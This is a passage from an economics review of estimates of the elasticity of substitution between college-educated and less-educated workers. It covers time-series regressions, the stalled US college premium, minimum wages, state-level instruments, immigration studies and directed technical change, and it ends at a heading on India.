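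Katz's 2025 slides for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, offer a partial answer. Katz agrees that demand for college workers accelerated after the Second World War, but adds that demand for high-school graduates had grown similarly fast before the war. Early twentieth-century factories and offices needed many people who could read plans and keep records, while later technology favoured people with degrees. On this view, overall demand for schooling grew steadily but shifted from high school to college. That shift would explain the acceleration after 1959, but the regression did not include it, and it does not explain the slowdown after 1992.

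Katz also attributes three-quarters of the difference between 1939–1979 and the years after 1980 to slower growth in the supply of graduates, and one quarter to faster growth in demand. This division depends on σ because, for given wages and quantities, the part that supply explains is proportional to 1/σ. If the three-quarters figure is based on a σ of 1.6, as in Goldin and Katz's preferred equation, it would fall to 30 per cent at a σ of 4.

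Francis assigns supply a smaller role. In Goldin and Katz's preferred equation, relative supply accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation in the premium between 1914 and 2005, while the trend, its breaks and the term for 1949 account for about 80 per cent. These shares fairly describe what makes the equation fit, but they are a poor measure of how strongly supply affects wages, because supply and demand can both have large effects that cancel out. If both had grown by 4 per cent a year, the premium would have been constant and supply would have explained none of its variation, even though wages would have been very different if universities had stopped expanding.

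### Whether the regression is spurious

Relative supply and the premium both change slowly from year to year. When two series drift like this, an ordinary regression often shows a strong link between them even if neither affects the other, a result known as a spurious regression. A series has a unit root if the effects of a shock never fade. Relative supply and the premium can both have unit roots and still be cointegrated, meaning that they have a genuine long-run relationship in which the premium keeps returning to the level that supply and the trend predict.

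Francis found no evidence that the premium and relative supply are cointegrated. For 1963–1987, the tests could not rule out a unit root in the premium, in relative supply or in the errors of the regression. The test statistic for the errors was −2.5, and cointegration required a value below −4.2. With data up to 2023, the statistic was −1.1, against a threshold of −3.6. Two other tests led to the same conclusion, including one that allows the relationship to change at an unknown date. These results largely agree with those in Joseph Richardson's 2025 working paper, *Unpacking Skill Supply and Wages*, which had tested the data for 1963–2017.

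As Francis acknowledges, tests of this kind have low power, meaning that they often miss a relationship that exists. If the premium takes five or ten years to return to its usual level after a shock, 25 annual observations contain very few complete returns, and the premium looks much like a series that never returns. One of Francis's tests starts from the opposite assumption, that the series are cointegrated, and rejects it. Low power cannot explain that rejection, but tests of this type too often reject cointegration that exists when deviations last a long time.

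Even if the tests are right, the number of graduates may still affect their pay. If σ were 1.4 but relative demand moved irregularly as new technologies arrived and trade patterns changed, the premium would drift away from any linear combination of supply and time, and the tests would find no cointegration. Katz and Murphy's assumption about demand would then be wrong and their regression could not reliably estimate σ, but the true σ could still be low.

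Researchers often deal with drifting series by using year-to-year changes. Francis regressed the yearly change in the premium on the yearly change in relative supply for 1963–2023 and found a coefficient of −0.049 (standard error 0.084). Taken literally, this implies a σ of about 20. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.21 to +0.12, which excludes any σ below about 4.7, including every estimate in the table. Adding the previous year's changes to the regression made little difference.

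That coefficient is hard to take literally, because yearly changes remove the long movements in supply that the model is about but keep the survey's errors. If the true growth of relative supply typically varies by 1 log point from year to year, and the survey's estimate of the level of relative supply is typically off by 1 log point, the noise in yearly changes has twice the variance of the true growth, since each change contains the errors from two years. Noise in a variable biases its coefficient towards zero, and here a true coefficient of −0.7 would appear as about −0.23. In levels, where supply may depart from its trend by 5 log points, the same errors would reduce it only to −0.67.

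Under those assumptions, noise would explain much, but not all, of the difference between −0.7 and Francis's estimate. Measuring supply by hours worked adds another bias. When employers want more graduates, graduates' hours and pay both rise, which makes extra supply appear to raise wages. This bias matters more for yearly changes, because hours respond quickly while the number of people with degrees changes little in a single year.

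Francis reports two other methods whose results agree with those from yearly changes. The first is a standard correction for errors that persist from year to year, which gives coefficients between −0.04 and −0.05 when the equation includes a time trend. But Francis notes that the estimated persistence is so high, between 0.92 and 0.97, that the correction is nearly the same as taking yearly changes. It therefore has the same problem with noise. The second method separates long-run from short-run effects and gives positive long-run coefficients for supply. Only the coefficient from the equation without a time trend is statistically significant, and that equation omits the growth in demand that the model needs to explain why graduates' numbers and pay both rose.

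Francis also revives an older objection to production functions for a whole economy. Henry Phelps Brown argued in 1957 that a Cobb–Douglas function can fit national data simply because output equals wages plus profits by definition, so a good fit does not show that workers earn their marginal product. Franklin Fisher later simulated economies in which no valid aggregate production function existed and still obtained close fits. The accounting argument is less damaging here, because no definition links the ratio of two groups' wages to the ratio of their numbers. Fisher's result is more relevant because firms differ in their technology and products, so a national σ may summarise one period well but change when the mix of firms changes.

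These tests show that the estimate of 1.4 has much less support than its standard error suggests, because it depends on the assumption that demand grew smoothly, which later data contradict. But they do not provide a reliable alternative. A σ of 20 would make graduates and non-graduates nearly perfect substitutes, and the coefficient that implies it comes from the noisiest data.

### The stalled premium after 2000

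The American college wage premium stopped rising around 2000. Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025), in *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, calculate that college graduates earned about 47 per cent more than high-school graduates in 1961 and 75 per cent more in 2023. Most of the increase came between 1980 and 2000. Since then the premium has stayed between about 67 and 80 per cent, while the relative supply of graduates has continued to grow. The total quantity of college labour overtook that of high-school labour around 2018.

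When the premium is flat, relative demand must be growing as fast as relative supply, whatever σ is. But σ affects how large a slowdown in demand growth this represents. An example is a shift from the earlier case, in which the premium rises by 1 per cent a year and relative supply by 3 per cent, to one in which the premium stops rising and relative supply grows by 2 per cent.

| σ | Growth of relative demand: before | After | Growth of AS/AU: before | After |
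|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.8% | 2% | −19% | −10% |
| 1.4 | 4.4% | 2% | +11% | +5% |
| 2.5 | 5.5% | 2% | +3.7% | +1.3% |
| 6 | 9% | 2% | +1.8% | +0.4% |

Demand growth slows in every row, by less than 2 percentage points when σ is 0.8 and by 7 points when it is 6. If all technical change is factor-augmenting and σ is above 1, the stall means technology favoured graduates less than before. If σ is below 1, technology favoured non-graduates, but less than before. In the task model, the figure of 2 per cent is the share of unskilled work automated each year.

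Bengali and colleagues attribute the stall mainly to slower skill-biased technical change. They divided workers by age and sex as well as education, extending a method that Card and Lemieux developed for men of different ages, and fitted the model separately to the years before and after 1997. Between the two periods, the supply coefficient went from −0.399 to −0.168, so σ rose from about 2.5 to about 6.0, and the trend coefficient fell from 0.020 to 0.005. An equation fitted only to the early years would have overpredicted the premium in 2023 by about 25 log points.

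Part of the fourfold decline in the trend coefficient comes from the change in σ, so the decline overstates the slowdown in demand for graduates. Multiplying each trend coefficient by σ shows that relative demand grew by 5 per cent a year in the early period and 3 per cent in the later one. The implied growth of factor-augmenting technology fell more sharply, from about 3.3 to 0.6 per cent a year.

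The estimate of 6.0 is imprecise. Its reported standard error implies a range of about 3 to about 35. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the later sample's 432 observations come from 16 groups of workers over 27 years, and all the groups in a given year share the same aggregate relative supply.

The estimate of σ again depends on the assumed demand trend. For 1961–2023, a straight trend gives 7.0 and a curved one gives 2.4. Bengali and colleagues prefer an equation with a curved demand trend and a σ that changes over time. It fits the premium closely, but near the end of the sample it implies that more graduates would raise graduates' relative pay, which the model does not allow. They put little weight on this result because regressions on shorter, overlapping periods kept the expected sign. They also count a rise in σ as a change in demand, because σ is a feature of production,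 so their conclusion that demand explains the stall is partly true by definition.

Some evidence from outside the wage equation supports a slowdown. Bengali and colleagues report that online job advertisements asking for a degree have declined since 2010 relative to those asking for a high-school diploma. The Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025) concludes that the relative productivity of college-educated labour has stopped rising since 2000, and warns that a further increase in graduates' share of employment would probably lower their wage premium. The reduction would be small if σ is now as high as 6.

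Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026) propose that demand growth may slow as technologies age. Employers may need graduates to introduce a new system and work out how to use it, but once the work is routine, people with less education can do it. An economy with fewer new technologies would then need fewer additional graduates. This process could also raise σ, because standard procedures make it easier to replace one kind of worker with the other.

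### Changes in the quality of graduates

Another possible explanation is that graduates' skills changed. Katz and Murphy treated this as secondary, but Bowlus, Lochner and colleagues (2023) give it much more weight in *Wages, Skills, and Skill-Biased Technical Change*. They trace several failures of the canonical model, including estimates of σ with the wrong sign and implausible paths of technical change, to errors in measuring the price and quantity of skill.

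Suppose colleges expand and admit students who are, on average, less well prepared than earlier ones. A regression that ignores this change attributes the whole decline in graduates' average pay to their larger number, so it exaggerates the effect of supply and underestimates σ.

*Wages and Employment*, an earlier paper by Robinson and coauthors, found a σ of 1.4 to 1.8 for Katz and Murphy's original period using the standard method. Allowing for differences between cohorts gave a higher σ and a much smaller role for skill-biased technical change. This makes it less puzzling that the premium did not keep rising, because the model no longer requires a rapid demand trend that suddenly slowed.

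The correction also matters for education policy. If a tuition subsidy sends more people to college and σ is low, graduates' pay drops considerably, which discourages others from enrolling and can undo most of the subsidy's effect. With the higher σ, pay drops less and enrolment rises more.

Fonseca, Lalé and colleagues (2025), in *The College Premium Rollercoaster and the Rebound of Lifetime Wage Growth*, estimate a σ of about 2 from US census data for 1940–2020. Their model includes differences between cohorts and lets people choose how much education and training to get. Accounting for changes in worker quality therefore does not always lead to a very high estimate of σ.

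### Minimum wages and unions

David Card and John DiNardo argued in 2002 that much of the rise in inequality in the 1980s had little to do with technology. They pointed mainly to the falling real value of the minimum wage. A lower minimum wage reduces pay at the bottom, where few workers have degrees, and so widens the college premium. Weaker unions can have a similar effect. The time trend in the canonical model includes the effects of these changes as well as those of technology. Estimates that don't account for them separately will show fast growth in the demand for graduates in the 1980s and a puzzling slowdown once the minimum wage stops falling.

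Vogel (2022), in *The Race Between Education, Technology, and Institutions*, extended the canonical model to include minimum wages, unemployment and employers' power to set wages. In both the national and state-level estimates, the minimum wage played a central role in the history of the premium. According to the *Hutchins Roundup* (2022), a research digest, Vogel attributed half of the premium's rise in the 1980s to a shortage of graduates and a third to the falling real minimum wage.

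Vogel reports that including the minimum wage also improved the model's predictions for years outside the sample. This is stronger evidence for including it than a closer fit within the sample, which the trend breaks also achieved. Researchers can also measure the minimum wage, so they do not have to infer its path from the premium they are trying to explain.

Leaving out the minimum wage probably biases σ downwards. The real minimum wage fell in the 1980s, just when the relative supply of graduates was growing slowly, and both changes raised the graduate premium. A regression that includes only supply attributes part of the minimum wage's effect to supply, and so overstates how strongly supply affects the premium. Omitting changes in worker quality can have the same effect, so correcting for either would tend to raise σ above the 1.4 that Katz and Murphy found.

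In the 2025 slides, Katz accepts several of these amendments. Katz maintains that the race between education and technology explains the nineteenth and twentieth centuries well, citing the book and a 2020 paper with Autor and Goldin that extended the annual data to 2017. But Katz says the account "needs tweaks" for the twenty-first century. One is to include the minimum wage, which reduces the slowdown in demand since the 1990s. Another is to model tasks separately, because demand for analytical skills alone appears to have slowed in the 2000s while demand for people who combine them with social skills grew.

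The slides also compare the premium with the model's predictions up to 2023. The two diverge after the pandemic, and Katz lists remote work, AI, tight labour markets and inflation as possible reasons. By Katz's calculation, rising returns to education accounted for 75 per cent of the increase in US wage inequality between 1980 and 2000 but only 33 per cent between 2000 and 2023. The other major source since 1980 has been growing inequality among college-educated workers, including the rise of the top 1 per cent. A model with only two kinds of labour cannot explain that part of the increase at any value of σ.

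## Estimates from age groups, regions and immigration

The main weakness of the national estimates is that they rely on an assumed path of demand. Comparing many places or groups of workers in the same year partly avoids this problem. Suppose that over a decade new technology would by itself raise the college premium by 15 log points in every American state. Relative supply grows by 30 log points in Texas, where the premium stays flat, and by 20 in Ohio, where the premium rises by 5. Technology affected both states equally, so it cannot explain the difference. Supply grew by 10 log points more in Texas and the premium by 5 less, so σ is 10 divided by 5, or 2. The answer would be the same if technology had added 40 log points instead of 15.

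In a regression, a separate constant for each year, called a year effect, removes whatever affected all states equally in that year. A constant for each state removes permanent differences between states. Researchers then don't have to assume that national demand followed a straight line, but they still have to assume that demand did not grow faster in states where supply grew faster.

### Older and younger graduates

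Over about 30 years, the college premium for younger American men doubled while the premium for older men hardly changed. The canonical model cannot explain this, because it treats a graduate of 28 and a graduate of 55 as interchangeable. Card and Lemieux (2001), in *Can Falling Supply Explain the Rising Return to College for Younger Men?*, dropped that assumption. In their model, workers of different ages with the same education are imperfect substitutes, and the premium in age group j is

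ln(wSj/wUj) = constant_j + D − (1/σ)·ln(S/U) − (1/σA)·[ln(Sj/Uj) − ln(S/U)]

D is the effect of technology on the premium, and this effect is the same at every age. σ is still the elasticity between college and high-school workers, and σA is the elasticity between age groups with the same education. The term in square brackets measures how much more plentiful graduates are in one age group than in the workforce as a whole.

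Suppose σ is 2, σA is 5, and workers under 30 make up a fifth of each education group. If the relative supply of graduates rises by 10 per cent among the young and not at all among older workers, it rises by 2 per cent overall. The overall increase lowers the premium by 1 per cent at every age. The premium falls by a further 8/5, or 1.6 per cent, among the young because their relative supply grew by 8 points more than the overall supply. It rises by 2/5, or 0.4 per cent, among older workers because theirs grew by 2 points less. In total, the premium falls by 2.6 per cent for the young and by 0.6 per cent for older workers.

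The two age groups' premiums differ by 2 percentage points after a 10-point difference in supply, which implies a σA of 5. This comparison can't be used to estimate σ, because all age groups in a given year share the same overall supply, and a year effect removes the influence of both that supply and technology. To estimate σ, Card and Lemieux had to return to changes over time and assume a trend in demand, as Katz and Murphy did. Their σA of roughly 5 is therefore well identified, but their σ of about 2 to 2.5 is open to the same objections as the national estimates. The same is true of the extended version by Bengali and colleagues.

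Card and Lemieux attribute the rising premium for young men to slower growth in college attendance, starting with men born in the early 1950s. As these men replaced earlier cohorts in the younger age groups, young graduates became scarcer than they would have been if the earlier trend had continued. In Britain and Canada, the premium for younger men also rose relative to that for older men.

*Wages and Employment* explains the same pattern without assuming that workers of different ages are imperfect substitutes. Changes in the skills of graduates and non-graduates from one cohort to the next would make the measured premium differ between young and old workers, even if employers regarded the two age groups as interchangeable. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because both predict that a cohort keeps its unusual premium as it ages, either because its graduates remain scarce or because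 they remain more skilled.

### School-attendance laws in the American states

States differ in their overall supply of educated workers, so comparing them can identify σ itself. But supply responds to demand. If an aircraft maker opens a plant in Washington State, engineers' pay rises, more engineers move in and local teenagers have more reason to stay in school. Supply and the premium then rise together, which hides the tendency of extra supply to lower the premium. An ordinary regression gives a supply coefficient too close to zero and therefore a σ that is too high.

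Ciccone and Peri (2004), in *Long-Run Substitutability between More and Less Educated Workers*, used state laws on child labour and compulsory school attendance as an instrument, a variable that changes supply for reasons unrelated to demand. Child-labour laws required between six and nine years of schooling before a child could work, and attendance laws required between eight and eleven. For each state and year, Ciccone and Peri calculated what share of workers had been subject to each law at age 14. They then used only the variation in education that these shares predict.

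The data cover the 48 mainland states in the five censuses from 1950 to 1990, or 240 observations. Ciccone and Peri compare workers who finished high school with those who dropped out. They chose this division partly because the laws mainly affected whether people finished high school. Education also changed most at this level, as dropouts fell from 60 per cent of the workforce in their sample to 12 per cent. They measured wages only for US-born white men aged 40 to 50, to keep changes in age, sex and race from affecting the premium.

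Without state or year effects, the regression gives σ the wrong sign, because states with more educated workers also paid them a higher premium. Adding those effects gives a σ of about 3, and using the instruments lowers it to between 1.2 and 2, depending on the statistical method and the measure of supply. The preferred estimate is 1.5, with a standard error of 0.44. If supply responds to demand, one would expect the instruments to lower the estimate.

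Ciccone and Peri found similar values for 1950–1970 (1.6) and 1970–1990 (1.5), though with somewhat larger standard errors. They also used the more flexible translog formula, which gave average values of 1.5 to 2.

The instruments are valid only if changes in the laws were unrelated to later changes in the demand for educated workers. This is plausible because legislators could hardly have anticipated what employers would want three decades later. A man aged 45 in 1950, for example, was 14 in 1919. The laws also mainly affected attendance in the grades they targeted, whereas a general rise in the demand for education would have affected other grades too.

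These estimates could still be biased. States that tightened their laws may also have improved their schools or attracted new industries, either of which could have affected the premium directly. The laws also changed who was in each group. If a law makes a fairly able pupil finish high school, the dropout group loses one of its most able members and the graduate group gains one of its least able, so average pay may fall in both groups and the premium could move either way.

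Migration could also bias the estimates. Matching workers to the laws of the state where they were born predicts their schooling better, but states with booming demand may attract people from places with stricter laws, which would make the instrument correlated with demand. Matching workers to the state where they live now reduces this problem but misclassifies everyone who has moved between states since the age of 14. Ciccone and Peri prefer the second method, and the two give similar results. Their statistical tests do not reject the instruments at the 5 per cent level, but such tests only check whether the different laws imply the same σ, so they can miss a flaw that all the laws share.

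The instruments are also weak. In the preferred version they explain less than 6 per cent of the variation in supply that remains after the state and year effects. The F-statistic, which measures their joint strength, is 1.84, below the usual rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Weak instruments bias the standard estimate towards that of the ordinary regression, in this case towards 3, so they are more likely to have raised σ than lowered it. A method less sensitive to weak instruments gives 1.2 to 1.9.

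The 95 per cent confidence interval for σ, calculated from the estimate of 1/σ, runs from just under 1 to about 3.5. The data therefore suggest a value well below the usual estimate of 3, although the interval includes 3. It narrowly excludes the range of 0.6 to 0.9 that Havranek and colleagues propose for the United States.

### A sudden supply of Palestinian graduates

Education levels change slowly in the United States, but they changed abruptly in the West Bank and Gaza Strip after new colleges and universities opened there in the late 1970s and early 1980s (Daoud, 2005). Angrist (1995), in *The Economic Returns to Schooling in the West Bank and Gaza Strip*, used labour-force surveys from 1981 to 1991 to study how pay changed. Between 1981 and 1987, wage differences between schooling groups fell by well over half.

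Returns to schooling among Israeli Jews, the comparison group, were stable over the period, so a change common to the whole region is an unlikely explanation. Angrist concluded that supply and demand within a separate Palestinian market largely determined what graduates earned. Palestinians could work in Israel, but the jobs open to them there, mostly in construction, farming and services, required little schooling, so graduates had to look for graduate jobs in the crowded local market.

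*The Palestinian Labor Market over the Last Three Decades* (Hallaq, 2020) reports that the premium for men with 13 to 15 years of schooling had fallen almost to zero by 1988. But demand for graduates was probably falling too. Jobs in the Gulf states became scarcer after 1982, schools and other public services funded by Jordan grew more slowly after 1983, and the first Intifada disrupted the economy from late 1987. Returns to schooling partly recovered when the new Palestinian Authority began hiring in the mid-1990s.

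A hypothetical example shows how much a shift in demand could matter. If the relative supply of graduates doubled, a rise of 69 log points, and the premium fell by 30 log points, σ would be 2.3 with constant demand. If relative demand also fell by 20 log points, σ would be 3. Angrist's study is therefore strong evidence that σ is finite, but weaker evidence for any particular value.

### Immigration and the number of workers who share a shock

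Immigration also changes the supply of workers with different levels of education, much more in some cities than in others. Card (2009), in *Immigration and Inequality*, compared American cities and concluded that σ between college and high-school workers is about 2, in line with national estimates. Card also concluded that dropouts and high-school graduates are perfect substitutes, and that immigrants and natives with the same education are imperfect substitutes. On these estimates, immigration had little effect on the relative wages of natives and accounted for 5 per cent of the rise in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000.

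Other economists dispute Card's conclusions about dropouts and immigrants much more than the value of 2. An example shows why those conclusions matter. Take a workforce of 10 dropouts, 50 high-school graduates and 40 college workers, with σ between college and non-college workers at 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, dropouts and high-school graduates earn the same to begin with. One more dropout arrives from abroad. This increases the number of dropouts by 10 per cent but the number of non-college workers by less than 2 per cent. The effect on each group's pay depends on the elasticity between dropouts and high-school graduates:

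| Elasticity between dropouts and high-school graduates | Dropouts' pay relative to college workers | High-school graduates' pay relative to college workers |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | −0.8% | −0.8% |
| 7.4 | −1.9% | −0.6% |
| 2 | −4.8% | none |

If employers see no difference between dropouts and other non-college workers, each of the 60 non-college workers loses 0.8 per cent relative to college workers. If the elasticity between the two groups is 2, the whole loss falls on the 10 dropouts, who each lose six times as much. The average loss among non-college workers is 0.8 per cent in every row because it depends only on σ between college and non-college workers. The disputed elasticity determines how that loss is divided. The same would apply if machines took over work that mainly dropouts do.

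Ottaviano and Peri (2008), in *Immigration and National Wages*, studied the national labour market and also stressed that the results depend heavily on whether dropouts are treated as a separate group. In a later article, *Rethinking the effect of immigration on wages*, they found that immigration since 1990 had raised the average wage of natives by 0.6 per cent and lowered that of earlier immigrants by about 6 per cent. Earlier immigrants fared worse because new arrivals compete most directly with them. They put the elasticity of substitution between immigrants and natives with similar skills at around 20. At that value, a 10 per cent increase in the number of immigrants lowers immigrants' pay relative to natives' by about half a per cent.

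Borjas, Grogger and Hanson (2011), in *Substitution Between Immigrants, Natives, and Skill Groups*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that similarly skilled immigrants and natives are perfect substitutes. Ottaviano and Peri had estimated an elasticity of 18.8 for men. Borjas, Grogger and Hanson first excluded the self-employed from the wage figures, as Ottaviano and Peri had meant to do, which raised the elasticity to 21.7. They then gave more weight to groups whose wages the census measures more precisely, which raised it to 33. Finally, they averaged the logarithms of wages instead of taking the logarithm of the average, which raised it to 125, a value statistically indistinguishable from infinity.

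Borjas and colleagues state that the three corrections alone make the elasticity effectively infinite, which is true for their full sample but not for full-time workers. With all three corrections, the elasticity for full-time men is about 30, and the data clearly reject perfect substitution. That rejection disappears only when the regression also allows for lasting differences between groups defined by education and experience. Borjas and colleagues have good reason to include these differences, since immigrant dropouts often left school much earlier than native ones.

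They were more cautious about dropouts and high-school graduates. Using national data from 1963 onwards, they estimated that elasticity under five assumptions about relative demand, and did the same for college and high-school workers:

| Assumed path of relative demand | High-school graduates and dropouts: supply coefficient | σ | College and high-school workers: supply coefficient | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
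| Straight line with a bend in 1992 | −0.135 | 7.4 | −0.619 | 1.6 |
| Straight line | −0.023 | 43.5 | −0.326 | 3.1 |
| Quadratic curve | +0.101 | wrong sign | −0.535 | 1.9 |
| Cubic curve | −0.047 | 21 | −0.529 | 1.9 |
| Straight line with a bend where it fits best | +0.119 | wrong sign | −0.604 | 1.7 |

For dropouts and high-school graduates, the estimates range from 7.4 to values that the model does not allow. Borjas and colleagues advise against drawing any conclusion about this elasticity from such regressions. For college and high-school workers, they describe the results as fairly robust. All five estimates of σ are above 1, though the highest is twice the lowest. Every version assumes that demand moved smoothly, an assumption that Francis's tests called into question.

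Economists choose a value for the disputed elasticity to suit the question they are studying. Peri (2017), for example, regards dropouts and high-school graduates as close substitutes, but uses an elasticity of 1.75 between them to estimate how much immigration could have harmed dropouts if the two groups were not close substitutes.

### Why a local elasticity can differ from the national one

Borjas (2003) objected to comparisons between cities because strong forces tend to equalise economic conditions across them. He therefore compared groups with different education and work experience in a single national market. One of these forces is trade. Suppose the relative supply of graduates rises by 10 per cent in one of 20 equally large states, and the national σ is 1.5. If the state were a closed economy, its graduate premium would fall by 6.7 per cent. But if its firms can sell software to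 the whole country at the national price, they can expand and hire the extra graduates without cutting graduate pay much. With completely free trade in everything the states produce, the extra graduates would affect wages as if they were spread over the whole country. National relative supply would rise by 0.5 per cent, so the premium would fall by about 0.3 per cent in all 20 states.

A researcher who compared the states would then find the same premium despite a large difference in supply, and would conclude that σ is infinite. The year effect would remove the fall of 0.3 per cent because every state shared it. The main attraction of these comparisons is that they remove common shocks, but in doing so they also remove any effect of supply that spreads across the country. In reality the local elasticity lies between the national value and infinity, because many services, such as haircuts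 and home care, have to be produced where customers live.

Migration has a similar result. If graduates leave a state where their pay has fallen, or fewer move in, pay recovers there and falls slightly elsewhere. The differences in supply that remain after people have moved will mostly reflect differences in demand, which again biases σ upwards unless researchers have a good instrument. This takes time. As Monras (2022), in *Local Adjustment to Immigrant-Driven Labor Supply Shocks*, notes, many studies find that immigration lowers the wages of some local workers in the short run but has small effects over ten years, which suggests that local economies recover. (Firms may also choose different technology where one kind of worker is plentiful.)

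In line with this account, Borjas and colleagues estimated a higher elasticity between dropouts and high-school graduates for smaller areas, at 7.4 for the nation, 14.5 across states and 41.7 across metropolitan areas. But differences in local demand may explain much of this pattern. When the researchers allowed each state its own demand trend, the state estimate fell to 8.4 or 6.6, close to the national one. The gap between the state and metropolitan estimates is also within the margin of error.

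Card's results also suggest that trade and migration do not completely erase local wage differences. Graduates move between cities more readily than less educated workers, so migration should especially raise the local elasticity between college and high-school workers. But Card estimated that elasticity at about 2 across cities, close to the national estimates, and found perfect substitution only between the two less mobile groups.

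If trade and migration raise local elasticities, the national σ should be no higher than Ciccone and Peri's state-level estimate of 1.5, apart from sampling error and any flaw in the instruments. A technology that reaches every state at once changes relative demand nationwide, so its effect on wages depends on the national σ.

However, the state-level studies disagree sharply about dropouts. When Ciccone and Peri counted only high-school graduates as the more educated group, they obtained an elasticity of 1.6 to 2 with instruments and about 3 without. Borjas and colleagues, also without instruments, obtained 14.5, almost five times as high. Ciccone and Peri used the wages of middle-aged white men only, from 1950 to 1990, while Borjas and colleagues used those of full-time workers of both sexes from 1960 to 2006. Neither study tests whether these differences explain the gap.

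## Long-run estimates from college expansions and cross-country comparisons

When the supply of graduates grows, a firm mostly has to work with its existing machines, software and job descriptions for the first two years. Over decades, it replaces its equipment and can choose methods that suit the workers it can find. *The Elasticity of Substitution Between Skilled and Unskilled Labor In Developing Countries* (Behar, 2023) gives two examples of firms choosing methods this way. Kenyan millers ground maize with hammer mills instead of roller mills because unskilled labour was abundant. Few manufacturers in Tanzania and Thailand adopted a new method of making cans, because there were too few skilled workers to use it. If skilled workers become plentiful, firms like these adopt methods that need them, and the demand for skill rises. The skill premium then recovers some of what it lost when supply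 grew, so σ is higher over decades than over years.

In *Labor Substitutability among Schooling Groups*, Bils, Kaymak and Wu (2022) regard the usual value of 1.5 as a short-run elasticity, because if technology responds slowly to supply, a time trend like Katz and Murphy's absorbs most of that response.

### Directed technical change

Daron Acemoglu modelled this process in 1998. In his model, inventors design machines for either skilled or unskilled workers, depending on which machines will earn them more. Behar's version describes a country that buys licences for foreign machines, but the steps are the same.

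The economy makes two goods. Skilled workers make one with machines designed for them, and unskilled workers make the other with theirs. AS is now the number of different machines for skilled workers, and AU the number for unskilled workers. As long as these numbers are fixed, the canonical model's premium equation applies. Leaving out constants, it is

wS/wU = (AS/AU)^((σ−1)/σ) · (S/U)^(−1/σ)

Now suppose the number of graduates rises. Machines for graduates have more potential users, which makes them more profitable to supply. But graduates also produce more of their good, so its price falls and firms will pay less for machines that make it. Combining the two effects, the profit on a skilled machine relative to an unskilled one is proportional to

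(S/U)^((σ−1)/σ) · (AS/AU)^(−1/σ)

If σ is above 1, the larger market outweighs the lower price, and suppliers introduce more machines for skilled workers. Each addition reduces the profit on the next. Suppliers stop when relative profit again equals the relative cost of supplying the two kinds of machine. If that relative cost is constant,

AS/AU = (S/U)^(σ−1)

and substituting this into the premium equation gives

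wS/wU = (S/U)^(σ−2)

The table shows what happens when the relative supply of graduates rises by 10 per cent.

| σ | Relative wage at first | AS/AU in the long run | Relative wage in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −11.2% | −1.9% | −10.8% |
| 1 | −9.1% | none | −9.1% |
| 1.5 | −6.2% | +4.9% | −4.7% |
| 2 | −4.7% | +10% | none |
| 2.5 | −3.7% | +15.4% | +4.9% |

Technology softens the initial fall in the skill premium at every σ except 1. At 0.8, suppliers shift towards machines used by unskilled workers, but these machines raise graduates' relative pay because σ is below 1. Above 2, the response is strong enough that a larger skilled workforce eventually raises the premium. Acemoglu suggested that the surge of American graduates in the 1970s could have caused both the fall in the premium that decade and its rise in the 1980s.

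The σ in these formulas is the short-run elasticity, which holds technology fixed. The long-run elasticity in this model is 1/(2−σ), which is 2 when σ is 1.5 and 4 when σ is 1.75. More graduates raise the premium only if the short-run elasticity exceeds 2, so a study that finds a long-run elasticity of 4 has not shown that they do.

The threshold of 2 assumes, among other things, that the relative cost of supplying new machines does not change with the number that already exist. If past inventions make similar ones easier to invent, the threshold is lower. For example, if the relative cost of skilled machines falls by 0.3 per cent whenever AS/AU rises by 1 per cent, the threshold is 1.7. If new skilled machines become harder to find, the threshold is above 2. Behar also notes that the exact exponent depends on the form of the model.

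The model also assumes that suppliers earn profits on their machines and sell to the market where the supply of skilled workers has changed. An extra thousand graduates in one small country hardly affect what inventors worldwide choose to develop, but they can affect which existing machines local firms adopt, which is the response in Behar's version. Finally, every machine in the model makes one group of workers more productive, so the model leaves out automation, in which machines take over a group's tasks.

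### New colleges in Norway

Between 1967 and 1981, new colleges opened in 15 of Norway's nearly 400 municipalities. They taught two- or three-year courses and did almost no research, so they could affect local technology mainly by producing graduates. Eight years after an opening, full-time enrolment averaged about a quarter of the number of college-educated workers in the area in 1970.

Carneiro, Liu and Salvanes (2018), in *The Supply of Skill and Endogenous Technical Change*, compared each of these municipalities with a synthetic control, a weighted average of municipalities that had no new college but were in the same part of the country. They chose the weights so that the two followed similar paths in the five years before the college opened. Ten years after the opening, the share of college-educated workers among people under 35 was nearly 4 percentage points higher than in the synthetic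 control.

Graduates' relative pay did not fall. Among younger workers, it was at first about the same as in the control areas and later became higher. Among older workers, whose schooling had hardly changed, it rose soon after the opening. The increase in young graduates should have slightly lowered older graduates' relative pay, so a rise in demand for graduates is the more likely explanation.

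To estimate σ, Carneiro and colleagues had to separate the effect of supply from the response of technology. They assumed that technology did not respond during the first two years, when few new graduates had arrived and firms had had little time to change their methods. This gave a σ of 1.07. After those two years, technology raised graduates' relative pay by an extra 1.5 per cent a year for a given supply. With σ at 1.07, their relative pay therefore rises unless the new college increases their relative supply by more than about 1.6 per cent a year. Assuming a delay of three or four years instead of two gave similar results.

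Data from manufacturing plants also suggest that technology changed. Ten years after a college opened, a 1 per cent increase in skilled labour added 0.078 per cent more to output than it would have without the college, while the contribution of unskilled labour fell by the same amount. Local firms' spending on research and development rose by more than 80 per cent, although this estimate comes from a few surveys, all conducted after the first colleges had opened.

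These results do not fit the basic directed-technology model. With a σ of 1.07, AS/AU should hardly respond to supply, and the premium should stay almost as low as it was at first. Carneiro and colleagues describe firms choosing between an old technology and a new one that costs more but makes better use of skilled workers. Firms switch only once skilled workers are plentiful enough to justify the cost, so demand for them can jump and the premium can rise even when σ is low.

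Relative pay rose only where the new college taught science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Where the college did not teach these subjects, relative pay hardly changed, even though the share of young graduates grew. If σ were 1.07 and technology had not responded in those places, relative pay should have fallen. Trade with the rest of Norway may have prevented this, in which case 1.07 predicts local wage responses poorly. The comparison between types of college is less reliable than the main one, because colleges may have offered science courses where industry already needed them.

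### A schooling programme in India

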